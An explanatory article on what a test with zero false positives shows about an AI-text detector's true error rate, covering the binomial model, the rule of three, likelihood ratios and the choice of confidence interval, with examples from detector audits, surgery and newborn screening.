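# Zero false positives: what a clean test shows about a detector's error rate, and how to combine tests of different sizes

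## How a detector's false positive rate is measured

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. Universities run student essays through detectors, and researchers use them to measure how much of the web AI now writes. Detectors err in both directions, but people worry most about false accusations, where a detector flags human writing as AI. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags. Testers estimate it by running the detector on texts they know people wrote and counting the flags. With the better detectors the count is now often zero, but a zero count doesn't mean the rate is zero. Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when a drug trial ends without a single case of a rare side effect.

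Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, audited four AI search engines (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) to measure how often they cite AI-written pages. For the audit, they compared two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human-written texts drawn at random from RAID, a public benchmark for AI-text detectors: 50 research abstracts, 50 Wikipedia pages, 50 Reddit posts and 50 news articles, all from before the release of ChatGPT. Neither detector flagged any of them. The appendix reports this as a "zero false positive rate", and the main text calls it relatively consistent with the makers' reported rate of roughly 1 in 10,000.

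The detector flagged 0 of the 200 human texts in the test. Reporting this as a false positive rate of zero goes beyond the data if the rate is meant to describe the detector and not just the sample, because it then covers every human text the detector will ever be given. A detector that wrongly flags 1 human text in 100 would still have a 13% chance of getting through 200 of them without an error. The result is therefore consistent with a rate of 1 in 10,000, but also with a rate of 1 in 100.

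Both detectors had zero false positives, so Allaham and Diakopoulos compared their misses. Of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text, Pangram missed 33 and GPTZero 32. They chose Pangram as the more cautious tool because it missed one more article. Pangram then labelled 3,056 of 19,154 cited pages, about 16%, as AI-generated. False positives probably don't change that figure much. By the rule of three (3 divided by the number of clean cases), the test is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, Pangram would have wrongly flagged at most about 287 pages, and the share would fall to a little over 14%, provided that ordinary web pages are no harder for Pangram than RAID texts. The difference between 1.5% and 0.01% would matter much more to a university that plans to confront individual students.

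### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors first compute a score and then derive a verdict from it. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the model card in which the developer reports the properties of one version of Pangram, describes a score between 0 and 1. Text scoring up to 0.25 counts as human, text scoring 0.75 or more counts as AI, and two bands of "AI-assisted" writing lie in between. GPTZero returns percentages for "AI", "human" and "mixed" that add up to 100. The meaning of a result such as "98% AI-generated" is therefore unclear. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) suggests that the figure could be the probability that AI generated the essay or the fraction of the text that looks AI-like.

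A detector's error rates depend less on what its score means than on its threshold, the score above which it flags a text. Lowering the threshold catches more AI writing but also wrongly flags more human writing. With enough human texts, a developer can choose the false positive rate in advance. The detectors in *IdeaLens* (2026) have a 1% false positive rate by construction, because their thresholds are set to flag exactly 1% of 80,000 human documents.

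A detector's false positive rate depends on the threshold used to flag a text. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had sent to an American master's program in public policy. They could treat every flag on the 2020 essays as false because those essays predate ChatGPT by two years. They tried several definitions of a flag and counted false positives by both essay and applicant.

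| What counts as a flag (2020 essays) | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence only | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% | 6.3% |

GPTZero's false positive rate on the same set of essays is 0.1% or 6.4%, depending on what counts as a flag and whether the rate is calculated per essay or per applicant. Each applicant submitted about five essays, and a single flag is enough to mark the applicant.

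### Two errors, two denominators

A false positive is a human-written text that the detector flags. A false negative is an AI-written text that it does not flag. Specificity, the term medical researchers prefer, is the share of human-written texts that the detector does not flag, so a false positive rate of 1% means the same thing as a specificity of 99%.

A false positive can occur only on a human-written text and a false negative only on an AI-written one, so the two rates have different denominators. For the false positive rate, the denominator is the number of human-written texts in the test corpus. Adding AI-written texts to the test provides no further information about false positives. Epoch AI measured the two rates separately when it tested three detectors in June 2026. On 495 human passages, Pangram and GPTZero made no errors, while Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 (3.8%). On 297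 passages in which AI models imitated a particular author's style, Pangram missed 30, GPTZero 32 and Originality.ai 53. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as an error on either kind of text, since no passage in the test was mixed.

Testers can often measure only one of a detector's two error rates. Isley and colleagues could compute false positive rates from thousands of essays written before ChatGPT. They had no record of who had used AI for the later essays, and they state that they cannot meaningfully estimate false negatives.

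Accuracy is the share of all texts that a detector judges correctly, so it combines false positives and missed AI texts in one number. Allaham and Diakopoulos, for example, used a test set of 200 human-written and 200 AI-written texts. On a test set like theirs, a detector that wrongly flags 4 human texts and catches every AI text has an accuracy of 99%, and so does a detector that flags no human text and misses 4 AI texts. A teacher would have good reason to reject the first detector, which has a 2% false positive rate, and accept the second, but their accuracy is the same.

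When the set is not balanced, accuracy mostly reflects the more common kind of text. In the Pangram model card, Masrour and colleagues report 99.26% accuracy, a 0.01% false positive rate and a 0.93% false negative rate on a random sample of 66,855 texts from RAID. If each text counts once in the accuracy, these figures imply that about four fifths of the texts were AI-written. That leaves roughly 14,000 human texts as the denominator of the false positive rate, and 0.01% of those is one or two texts. A reader who took 66,855 as the denominator would overestimate the number of human texts nearly fivefold.

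### The observed rate and the true rate

The observed rate is the share of errors in one test. The true rate is the share the detector would get wrong in the long run on a stated population of texts, such as English-language essays by first-year students, with a fixed threshold and software version. The population matters because error rates vary with the kind of text. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025), written for Pangram's maker, gives Pangram an overall false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, but lists 0.004% for academic essays and 0.23% for recipes, more than fifty times as high. Miss rates vary too. In the audit of search engines, Pangram caught all 200 AI texts that Allaham and Diakopoulos had generated themselves but missed about 31% of the articles from the suspect websites, if all of those articles were AI-written.

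To get from an observed rate to a true one, statisticians need a model of how errors come about. The usual one is the binomial model. It treats a test as *n* trials, each with two possible outcomes, error or no error. Every trial has the same error probability *p*, and the trials are independent, so that an error on one text makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely. Rolling a die and counting sixes fits this description very well, with *p* equal to one sixth. Under the model, the probability of exactly *k* errors in *n* trials is

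P(*k* errors) = C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* texts are the ones with errors. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 200, the average number of errors is 2. The chance of exactly two is 27%, of exactly one also 27%, and of none 0.99^200, which is the 13% from above.

Errors on texts don't fully fit the binomial model, which assumes that they are independent and equally likely. The 495 passages that Epoch AI used came from 99 authors, five from each, and Epoch AI notes that they are not fully independent, since a writer whose style triggers one false positive may well trigger another. The error probability also varies with the kind of text. Of the 19 passages that Originality.ai wrongly flagged, 16 were fiction, though fiction made up only a third of the set. The binomial model is still the place to start because it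 is simple and we can then check how far a given test departs from it.

### What 95% confidence promises

A confidence interval is a range of true rates computed from the data by a fixed method. A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time over many repetitions. Suppose many people each roll a fair die 600 times, count the sixes, and use the usual textbook formula to compute a 95% interval for the probability of a six, which is 16.7%. Someone who rolls 90 sixes gets an interval from 12.1% to 17.9%, which contains the true value. Someone who rolls 120 sixes gets 16.8% to 23.2%, which just misses it, even though they made no mistake. About 5 in 100 intervals will miss the true value, and no one can tell from a single interval alone whether it is one of them. The same is true in detector testing, except that no one knows the true rate and the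 test is usually run only once.

Strictly, a 95% interval does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside it. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which is a set of probabilities assigned to the possible true rates before the test.

An ordinary 95% interval is two-sided, meaning it splits the 5% risk of missing the true value between its lower and upper ends. For a false accusation rate only the upper end matters, since no student suffers if the detector turns out better than its test. A one-sided 95% upper bound puts the whole 5% on the risk that the true rate is higher than the bound, so it is somewhat lower than the upper end of the two-sided interval. Originality.ai made 19 errors in 495 passages. The exact two-sided interval, which comes directly from the binomial formula, runs from 2.3% to 5.9%, while the one-sided upper bound is 5.6%. Both are valid,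 but comparing one detector's two-sided limit with another's one-sided bound can make detectors with identical test results look different.

### What small rates amount to in use

If an institution checks every paper, the expected number of false accusations is the true false positive rate times the number of human-written papers, here 100,000. The last column gives the binomial probability that a test of the size used in the search-engine audit would have produced no errors.

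| True false positive rate | Expected false flags among 100,000 human-written papers | Chance of no errors in a test on 200 human texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 82% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 98% |

Vanderbilt and Washington State University (WSU) have both estimated how many of their own students' papers a detector would wrongly flag. Vanderbilt's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) multiplies the 1% false positive rate that Turnitin gave for its detector at launch by the 75,000 papers the university submitted in 2022, and gets around 750 wrongly flagged papers. Nearly all of those papers predate ChatGPT, so it is fair to treat them all as human-written. WSU cancelled its contract for the same product in February 2026. According to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), WSU's memo counts nearly 150,000 assignments in a single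 term and, at 1%, almost 1,500 wrong flags. Students had ChatGPT by then, so some of the assignments may have been AI-written. Those cannot be false positives, so the figure is an upper limit if the true rate is 1%. The 1% rate is itself disputed. WSU's *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection* (2026) cites a claim of 1–2% from Turnitin and higher values from other studies.

The share of flags that are false also depends on what fraction of the texts are AI-written. Suppose 500 of 10,000 papers are AI-written and a detector with a 1% false positive rate catches all of them. It also flags 95 of the 9,500 human-written papers, so 16% of the flagged papers are human-written. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, as in a balanced test set, about 1% of the same detector's flags would be false.

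Over a degree, a student who writes 40 papers without AI, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, has a 33% chance of at least one. At 0.01% per paper, the chance is 0.4%. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) reports that Pangram's maker says its newest model, Pangram 4, makes one mistake per 24,000 documents. If those mistakes are false positives, the model would falsely flag about four of every 100,000 human-written papers, and a test on 200 human-written texts would produce no false positives more than 99% of the time.

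## What zero errors in n cases rule out

A test with no false positives cannot show that a detector's true false positive rate is zero, but it can rule out high rates, because a detector with a high rate would probably have made at least one error. Which rates it rules out depends on *n*, the number of human-written texts in the test, and can be calculated with the binomial model.

### Deriving the bound

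A detector with true rate *p* passes any one human-written text without an error with probability 1 − *p*. Under the binomial model it therefore passes all *n* of them with probability

P(no errors) = (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For 200 texts this probability is 37% at a true rate of 0.5%, 13% at 1%, 4.9% at 1.5% and 1.8% at 2%. Somewhere just below 1.5% it equals exactly 5%, and that rate is the one-sided 95% upper bound. To find it for any *n*, set the probability to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

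(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With *n* = 200, 0.05^(1/200) is 0.9851, so the bound is 1.49%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 5 in 100 tests of this size would come out clean.

The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 2.996 and *p* is about 3/*n*.

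The numerator 3 comes from the choice of 95% confidence. For 99% confidence it is 4.6, because ln 0.01 is −4.6. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at the upper end, which makes the numerator 3.7. *Detecting a single event*, a handout by the York health statistician Martin Bland, uses a two-sided interval and gives an upper limit of 3.6% after 100 clean cases. The one-sided bound for the same data is 2.95%.

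T. A. Louis published the result in a statistics journal in 1981. Doctors usually credit it to James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, who published "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983. Their examples, which Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) quote in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, include a surgeon with a perfect record, a vaccine trial without major side effects and an airline that has never had a fatal crash.

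Twelve years later, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) at the University of Cologne applied the rule to keyhole surgery in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Keyhole surgery was spreading fast, and surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. The group collected well-known reports of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the reports included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The rule of three gave upper limits on the risk of such an injury from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, which correspond to series of roughly 750 and 25 patients. Eypasch and colleagues concluded that calling such an operation "the method of choice" based on a single series was premature or even irresponsible.

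### The bound for tests of different sizes

| Cases without an error | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three (3/*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.50% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.50% |
| 306 | 0.974% | 0.980% |
| 1,992 | 0.150% | 0.151% |
| 9,687 | 0.0309% | 0.0310% |

The rule of three is easy to work out in your head, and it always gives a bound above the exact one, so it is conservative. It is too rough for very small tests. With 10 cases it overstates the bound by four percentage points, and with 2 cases it gives an impossible 150%, where the exact answer is 78%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it for more than 30 cases. From about 100 cases on, the two columns differ by less than 2% of their value.

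The last row comes from a real test. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) ran Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English documents trusted to be fully human-written, and Pangram flagged none of them. (One of the co-authors works for Pangram's maker.) Allaham and Diakopoulos had also found no false positives with Pangram, on 200 texts. Both observed rates are zero, but the bound from the larger test is 48 times lower. If a university checked 100,000 human-written papers similar to the test texts, the clean test on 200 texts would be compatible with almost 1,500 false flags, and the one on 9,687 with about 31.

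The small test has a higher bound because it has fewer cases, which does not mean that the detector did worse on it. Eypasch and colleagues likewise warn surgeons that a small series has a higher upper limit than a large one, but that this does not mean the operation is more dangerous.

### How many clean cases a target rate needs

The formula also works in the other direction. To find how many clean cases it takes to push the bound below a chosen rate *p*, solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *n* and round up:

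*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

This gives 299 cases for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%, so a rate ten times lower needs about ten times as many cases. Confirming the rate of 1 in 10,000 reported by Pangram's maker would take a clean test of about 30,000 texts, 150 times as many as the 200 in the search-engine audit. Confirming the 1 in 24,000 claimed for Pangram 4 would take almost 72,000.

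A developer can also use these numbers before the test to decide what they can claim from a clean result. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) describes a rule of this kind. The developer picks a tolerance, such as 1%, and works out the number of cases needed, here 299. If all of them are clean, the developer may say that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

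The rule rarely passes a bad detector, but it also fails many good ones. A detector with a true rate of 0.5% is within the tolerance but has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 299 texts. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A tester who wants a good detector to pass has to use more texts and allow a few errors.

The same formula limits how well a developer can set a threshold. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that compare a new text's score with the scores of a set of human-written texts and flag it only if it ranks high enough. To flag anything at a false positive rate of 0.1%, such a detector needs at least 999 human texts for comparison. With exactly 999, it flags a new text only if it scores higher than all of them. The 0.1% is an average over all the comparison sets the developer might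 have drawn, so the false positive rate with one particular set can be higher.

The threshold's true false positive rate exceeds 0.1% only if none of the 999 human texts scored in the top 0.1% of all human texts, and the probability of that is 0.999^999, or 37%. Reducing this probability to 5% takes 2,995 human texts, the same number needed for a test with zero false positives to rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence.

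### After one, two or three errors

The calculation barely changes if the detector makes an error or two in a long test. For *k* observed errors, the upper bound is the true error rate at which the probability of *k* or fewer errors is 5%. With *k* = 0, this is the equation already solved. For larger *k* there is no simple formula, but a computer can find the bound immediately. For each *k*, the bound in large tests is again close to a fixed number divided by *n*.

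| Errors observed | Upper bound in a large test | Cases needed for a bound below 1% | Cases needed for a bound below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 773 | 7,752 |

*Understanding P-values and confidence intervals* (2019), a textbook chapter for medical researchers, gives a sequence that is easier to remember: 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 for zero to four errors. It mixes the two conventions, since the 3 is the one-sided number and the 7, 9 and 10 are close to the two-sided ones. For three deaths among 500 patients, the shortcut gives 9/500, or 1.8%, while the exact two-sided limit is 1.74% and the one-sided bound is 1.54%.

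Each error raises the upper bound on a detector's error rate, and extra cases without errors lower it. A test with 2 errors in 20,100 texts has an upper bound of 0.0313%, while the clean test on 9,687 texts has a bound of 0.0309%. The two are practically equal as evidence against high error rates, although an advertisement could claim "zero false positives" only for the clean one. The larger test is also evidence that the rate is probably not much below 1 in 50,000. A clean test can't provide such evidence, because the lower limit after zero errors is always zero.

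Treating zero errors as special misleads people most when they compare detectors. Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose AI model from Google, who had written each of the 9,687 documents they had also given Pangram. Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none, so the upper bounds on their error rates are 0.049% and 0.031%. If both had the same true rate, a single error would be equally likely to come from either, so the result gives no reason to prefer Pangram. Desai and colleagues also say that errors are too rare for a definitive ranking.

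One error does settle one question. It proves that the true rate is above zero, which no number of clean cases could disprove.

### How much a clean result favours one rate over another

At 95% confidence, a clean result rules out rates above the upper bound, but it is not equally compatible with all the rates below it. With 200 cases, 1.4% and 0.01% are both below the bound, but a clean result is more probable if the true rate is 0.01%. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of the result under one true rate by its probability under another.

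A detector has an 82% chance of producing no false positives on 200 texts if its true false-positive rate is 0.1%, and a 13% chance if it is 1%. Someone who thought these two rates equally plausible before the test should consider the lower one about 6 times as likely after a clean result. A clean result is only 1.2 times as likely at 0.01% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps decide between those two.

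A clean result from a larger test can distinguish between lower error rates. Zero errors in 9,687 cases is about 6,000 times as likely if the false positive rate is 0.01% as if it is 0.1%. It is only 1.8 times as likely at 1 in 24,000 as at 1 in 10,000, the two rates Pangram advertises.

Kaur (2026) makes this argument about red-team evaluations in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. In these evaluations, testers send an AI model prompts meant to elicit harmful answers and count how often they succeed. A harmful answer corresponds to a false positive. Developers often report that they saw none, and Kaur calculates the probability that a model with a given true rate of harmful answers would produce that result. She calls this the false-certification probability.

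| True rate | 250 cases | 520 cases | 2,100 cases | 10,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

When a test is just large enough for one expected error, such as 10,000 cases run on a system that fails once in 10,000, the chance of a clean result is about 36.8%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A clean run on it is strong evidence against an error rate of 1% but weak evidence against a rate of 0.01%.

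Kaur measures the evidence from a clean result by comparing a rate *p* with half that rate, because halving is the reduction safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of *p* to *p*/2 is ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2))^*n*. For AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, a clean result is 14 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Halving is a demanding comparison because close rates are harder to tell apart than distant ones. A tenfold shift in the odds between 1% and 0.5% takes 458 clean cases, more than the 299 needed to bring the upper bound below 1%.

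How large the shift needs to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. That regulator should ask for a likelihood ratio of 100, which takes 915 clean cases at a rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. A university could do the same calculation by comparing the harm of a false accusation with that of a missed case of cheating.

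### When a clean result is worth more than an error

Kaur shows that whether a single failure tells you more than a run of successes depends on the failure rate. If failures are very rare, a clean test is expected whatever the exact rate, while one failure is surprising and favours the higher rate. If failures are fairly common, a clean test is the more surprising result, and so the more informative one.

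The two kinds of evidence are equally strong at a crossing rate. For the comparison of a rate with its half, this is about 0.69/*n*, which is 0.13% for 520 cases. Some likelihood ratios for that test size show how it works:

| Rates compared | One result: no errors | One result: a single error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 times as likely at the lower rate | 1.95 times as likely at the higher rate |
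| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.7 times as likely at the lower rate | 1.2 times as likely at the higher rate |
| 1% and 0.5% | 14 times as likely at the lower rate | 7 times as likely at the lower rate |

In the last row, even a single error is evidence for the lower rate. With 520 cases, a rate of 1% would produce about five errors and a rate of 0.5% between two and three, so one error is fewer than either predicts. A single error is evidence for the lower rate whenever the rate being tested is more than twice the crossing rate. Kaur's finding that a clean result outweighs one error is still correct there, but both results favor the lower rate. A clean result is stronger evidence for the lower rate than an error is against it only between the crossing rate and its double, here 0.13% to 0.27%.

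The crossing rate for a detector test on 200 human texts is about 0.35%, and for 9,687 texts it is about 0.007%. A clean result on the larger set is therefore useful evidence against much lower error rates than a clean result on the smaller set. Kaur assumes that a tester can run at most 100,000 cases. At that size, a clean result cannot double the odds in favour of the lower rate once the rate is below about 0.0014%, so testers who care about errors that rare need a different kind of evidence. All these calculations assume independent cases, and related cases provide less evidence than their number suggests.

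### A bound is not an estimate

The upper bound is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the data, and readers can misuse it as easily as they misuse the zero. Winkler and colleagues discuss an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent (a substance that makes organs visible on X-rays) that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has been given to 167 patients without a reaction. Its upper bound is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent.

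If the new agent's risk were the same as the old one's, 167 patients would pass without a reaction 78% of the time, so the result gives very little evidence about which agent is safer. A doctor who chose the old agent because 1.8% is more than 0.15% would be comparing a worst case for the new agent with an average for the old one.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object to the rule of three for this reason. They want decision makers to have a figure for the likely risk as well as the worst case, and they suggest 2/(5*n*), chosen to minimize the largest expected error. For a clean test on 200 texts, this estimate is 0.2%, while the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5%. They also point out that a calculation with several upper bounds is much more pessimistic than 95% confidence suggests, because the worst cases are unlikely to all be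 true at once.

Their objection is fair when someone needs a single best guess, but the formula cannot add information that the test did not collect. Two detectors with true rates of 0.1% and 0.001% will usually both produce no false positives on 200 texts, and the formula will give both the same estimate of 0.2%. For a university deciding whether a tool is safe enough to use on students, the worst case is still more relevant.

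The effect of using zero in a further calculation mattered personally to James Smith, one of these statisticians. His newborn daughter Casey tested positive in a screening programme for a genetic disorder that affects perhaps 1 in 250,000 babies. The programme had tested 13,000 newborns before her, and none had tested positive. Smith asked her doctor how likely she was to have the disorder, as *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes.

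The probability that Casey has the disorder depends almost entirely on the test's false positive rate. If the true rate is zero, like the observed rate, no healthy baby can test positive and Casey certainly has the disorder. If it is 3 in 13,000, the upper bound from the rule of three, the probability is 1.7%, and if it is 1 in 13,000, the probability is 4.9%. Smith and colleagues estimated 5.3%, using a prior based on what the test's developers knew about it.

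The upper bound on the false positive rate is cautious for a teacher deciding whether to accuse a student, because it makes a flag less convincing. It is not cautious for a doctor, because it can make a serious disease look less likely than it is. Taking the observed zero at face value would have been worse still, because it would have made Casey's disorder look certain. Follow-up tests showed that she did not have it, and she became the programme's first false positive.

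## Which interval to use when errors are few or absent

After a clean test on 200 human-written texts, the exact binomial calculation gives a one-sided upper bound of 1.49% on the false positive rate. Other intervals offered by statistical software have upper limits from 0% to 2.3% on the same data. The limits differ partly because some intervals use approximations that fail when there are no errors, and partly because statisticians disagree about what "95%" should mean for an interval.

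### Why two common methods return zero

The usual textbook interval, the Wald interval, takes the observed rate *p̂* and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

*p̂* ± 1.96 · √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*).

The standard error measures how much the observed rate would vary from one test to the next, and the formula estimates it from the observed rate. When *p̂* = 0, the estimated standard error is also 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. Taken literally, this would mean that a test with no false positives proves the detector never errs, whether the test used 200 texts or two.

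The ordinary bootstrap fails for a similar reason. It draws 200 results at random from the 200 observed ones, putting each back after drawing it, and computes the error rate of the new set. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the rates. After a clean test there are only correct results to draw, so every new set has an error rate of zero and the interval runs from zero to zero.

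The Wald and bootstrap intervals are still unreliable when a test finds one error. With 1 error in 200, the Wald interval runs from −0.5%, an impossible rate, to 1.5%, and the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 1.5%. The exact interval's upper limit is 2.75%.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate. For a 95% interval it should be about 95%, whatever that rate is. The Wald interval's coverage falls far below that when errors are rare. If a detector's true rate is 0.5%, 37% of tests on 200 texts produce no false positives, and each of those gives the interval 0 to 0, which excludes the true rate. Coverage is therefore 63%, and it falls further as the detector improves, to 18% at a true rate of 0.1% and 2% at 0.01%.

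Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that a larger test can lower the Wald interval's coverage. For a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 cases and then falls to 79.2% at 592, because the interval after a single error then ends just below 0.5%. All tests with one error, about 15% of them, therefore miss the true rate. Coverage recovers to 94.8% by 953 cases and drops again to 85.2% at 954.

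Textbooks often permit the Wald interval if the expected number of errors is at least 5. For a detector with a true rate of 0.01%, that would take 50,000 human-written texts. Brown and colleagues calculated that, even then, coverage can fall to 87.5%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found similar failures in simulated tests of AI models. They generated 80,000 small datasets with known true rates and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. With 100 cases, the 95% Wald interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also fell short of 95%. These averages overstate how well both methods work for testing detectors, because the simulated true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and few were close to zero.

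### Four intervals that work at zero

The Clopper–Pearson interval is the exact binomial interval. Its two-sided 95% version allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, so after a clean test on *n* texts the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), which is 1.83% for 200 texts.

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error from each candidate true rate and not from the observed one. It contains every rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. After a clean test, the highest such rate satisfies *p* = 1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Solving for *p* gives *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96, which is 1.88% for 200 texts. The general formula for *k* errors is

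(*k* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± (*z*√*n*/(*n* + *z*²)) · √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²/(4*n*)).

Agresti and Coull designed their interval for teaching, as a simpler version of Wilson's. It adds *z*²/2 errors and *z*²/2 correct results, roughly two of each, and applies the Wald formula to the new counts. A clean test on 200 texts becomes about 2 errors in 204, and the upper limit is 2.27%. The lower limit is negative, so users replace it with zero.

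The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. Its prior has the effect of adding half an error and half a correct result to the data, and the interval is the middle 95% of the updated distribution. The upper limit has no simple formula, but software gives 1.25% for a clean test on 200 texts. This limit equals the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for half an error fewer than the test found. After a clean test, that is minus half an error, which is why the limit is so low.

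| Method | 0 errors in 200, two-sided upper limit | 1 error in 200, two-sided upper limit | 0 errors in 200, one-sided upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% | 1.48% | 0% |
| Bootstrap | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jeffreys | 1.25% | 2.31% | 0.95% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.83% | 2.75% | 1.49% |
| Wilson | 1.88% | 2.78% | 1.33% |
| Agresti–Coull | 2.27% | 3.06% | 1.61% |

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval for tests of up to 40 cases and Agresti–Coull, the simplest of the three, for larger ones. They call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often well above 95%. Bowyer and colleagues also prefer Wilson or a Bayesian interval to Clopper–Pearson.

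That advice is for proportions in general and fits clean tests less well. With zero false positives, Agresti–Coull gives a higher upper limit than Clopper–Pearson, and the Jeffreys limit is too low. For a clean test on 200 texts, the Jeffreys limit is 1.25%, but a detector with a true rate just above that has an 8% chance of a clean test. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% at that end. Brown and colleagues proposed a modified Jeffreys interval to fix this. Its upper limit for a clean test is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), which is the Clopper–Pearson formula they otherwise advise against.

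The Wilson interval can also miss the true rate too often, but it does so by overstating the rate, which doesn't lead to false accusations. After one error in 200, its lower limit is 0.088%. If the true rate is just below that, every test of this size with at least one error gives an interval entirely above the true rate, and coverage drops to about 84%.

### 3/*n* or 3.7/*n*

Reporting the upper end of a two-sided interval (3.7/*n*) instead of the one-sided bound (3/*n*) raises the exact result by 23%, much more than the gap between Wilson and Clopper–Pearson.

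Many programs return two-sided intervals by default, so a tester who asks for a 95% exact interval for 200 clean texts gets an upper limit of 1.83% and may think the rule of three is wrong. The tester can get the one-sided 95% bound from the same program by asking for a 90% interval and using its upper end, because a two-sided 90% interval leaves 5% above it.

The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided interval also changes how large a test must be. Bringing the upper limit below 1% takes 299 clean cases with a one-sided interval and 368 with a two-sided one. Bland's two-sided figure of 350 is a rounded value from a table, and the limit at 350 cases is 1.05%.

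The Wilson interval gives a one-sided bound of 1.33%, which is too low. A detector with a true rate just above that would pass 200 texts without an error almost 7% of the time. As Brown and colleagues point out, many two-sided intervals have small errors at each end that cancel out, so good two-sided coverage doesn't guarantee a good one-sided bound.

### At least 95%, or about 95%

The journal printed comments from other statisticians alongside the paper by Brown and colleagues, and the main dispute was about coverage. George Casella objected to intervals whose coverage falls short of the stated level, writing that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta asked whether anyone would hire a fortune teller who was less accurate than advertised if they could hire one who was more accurate. They favoured more refined exact intervals, whose coverage never drops below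 95% and which are narrower than Clopper–Pearson intervals.

Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a guarantee of "at least 95%" is rarely as strong as it seems. In their view, a 95% interval should contain the true rate about 95% of the time. They also estimated that the guaranteed intervals are up to 8–10% wider on average.

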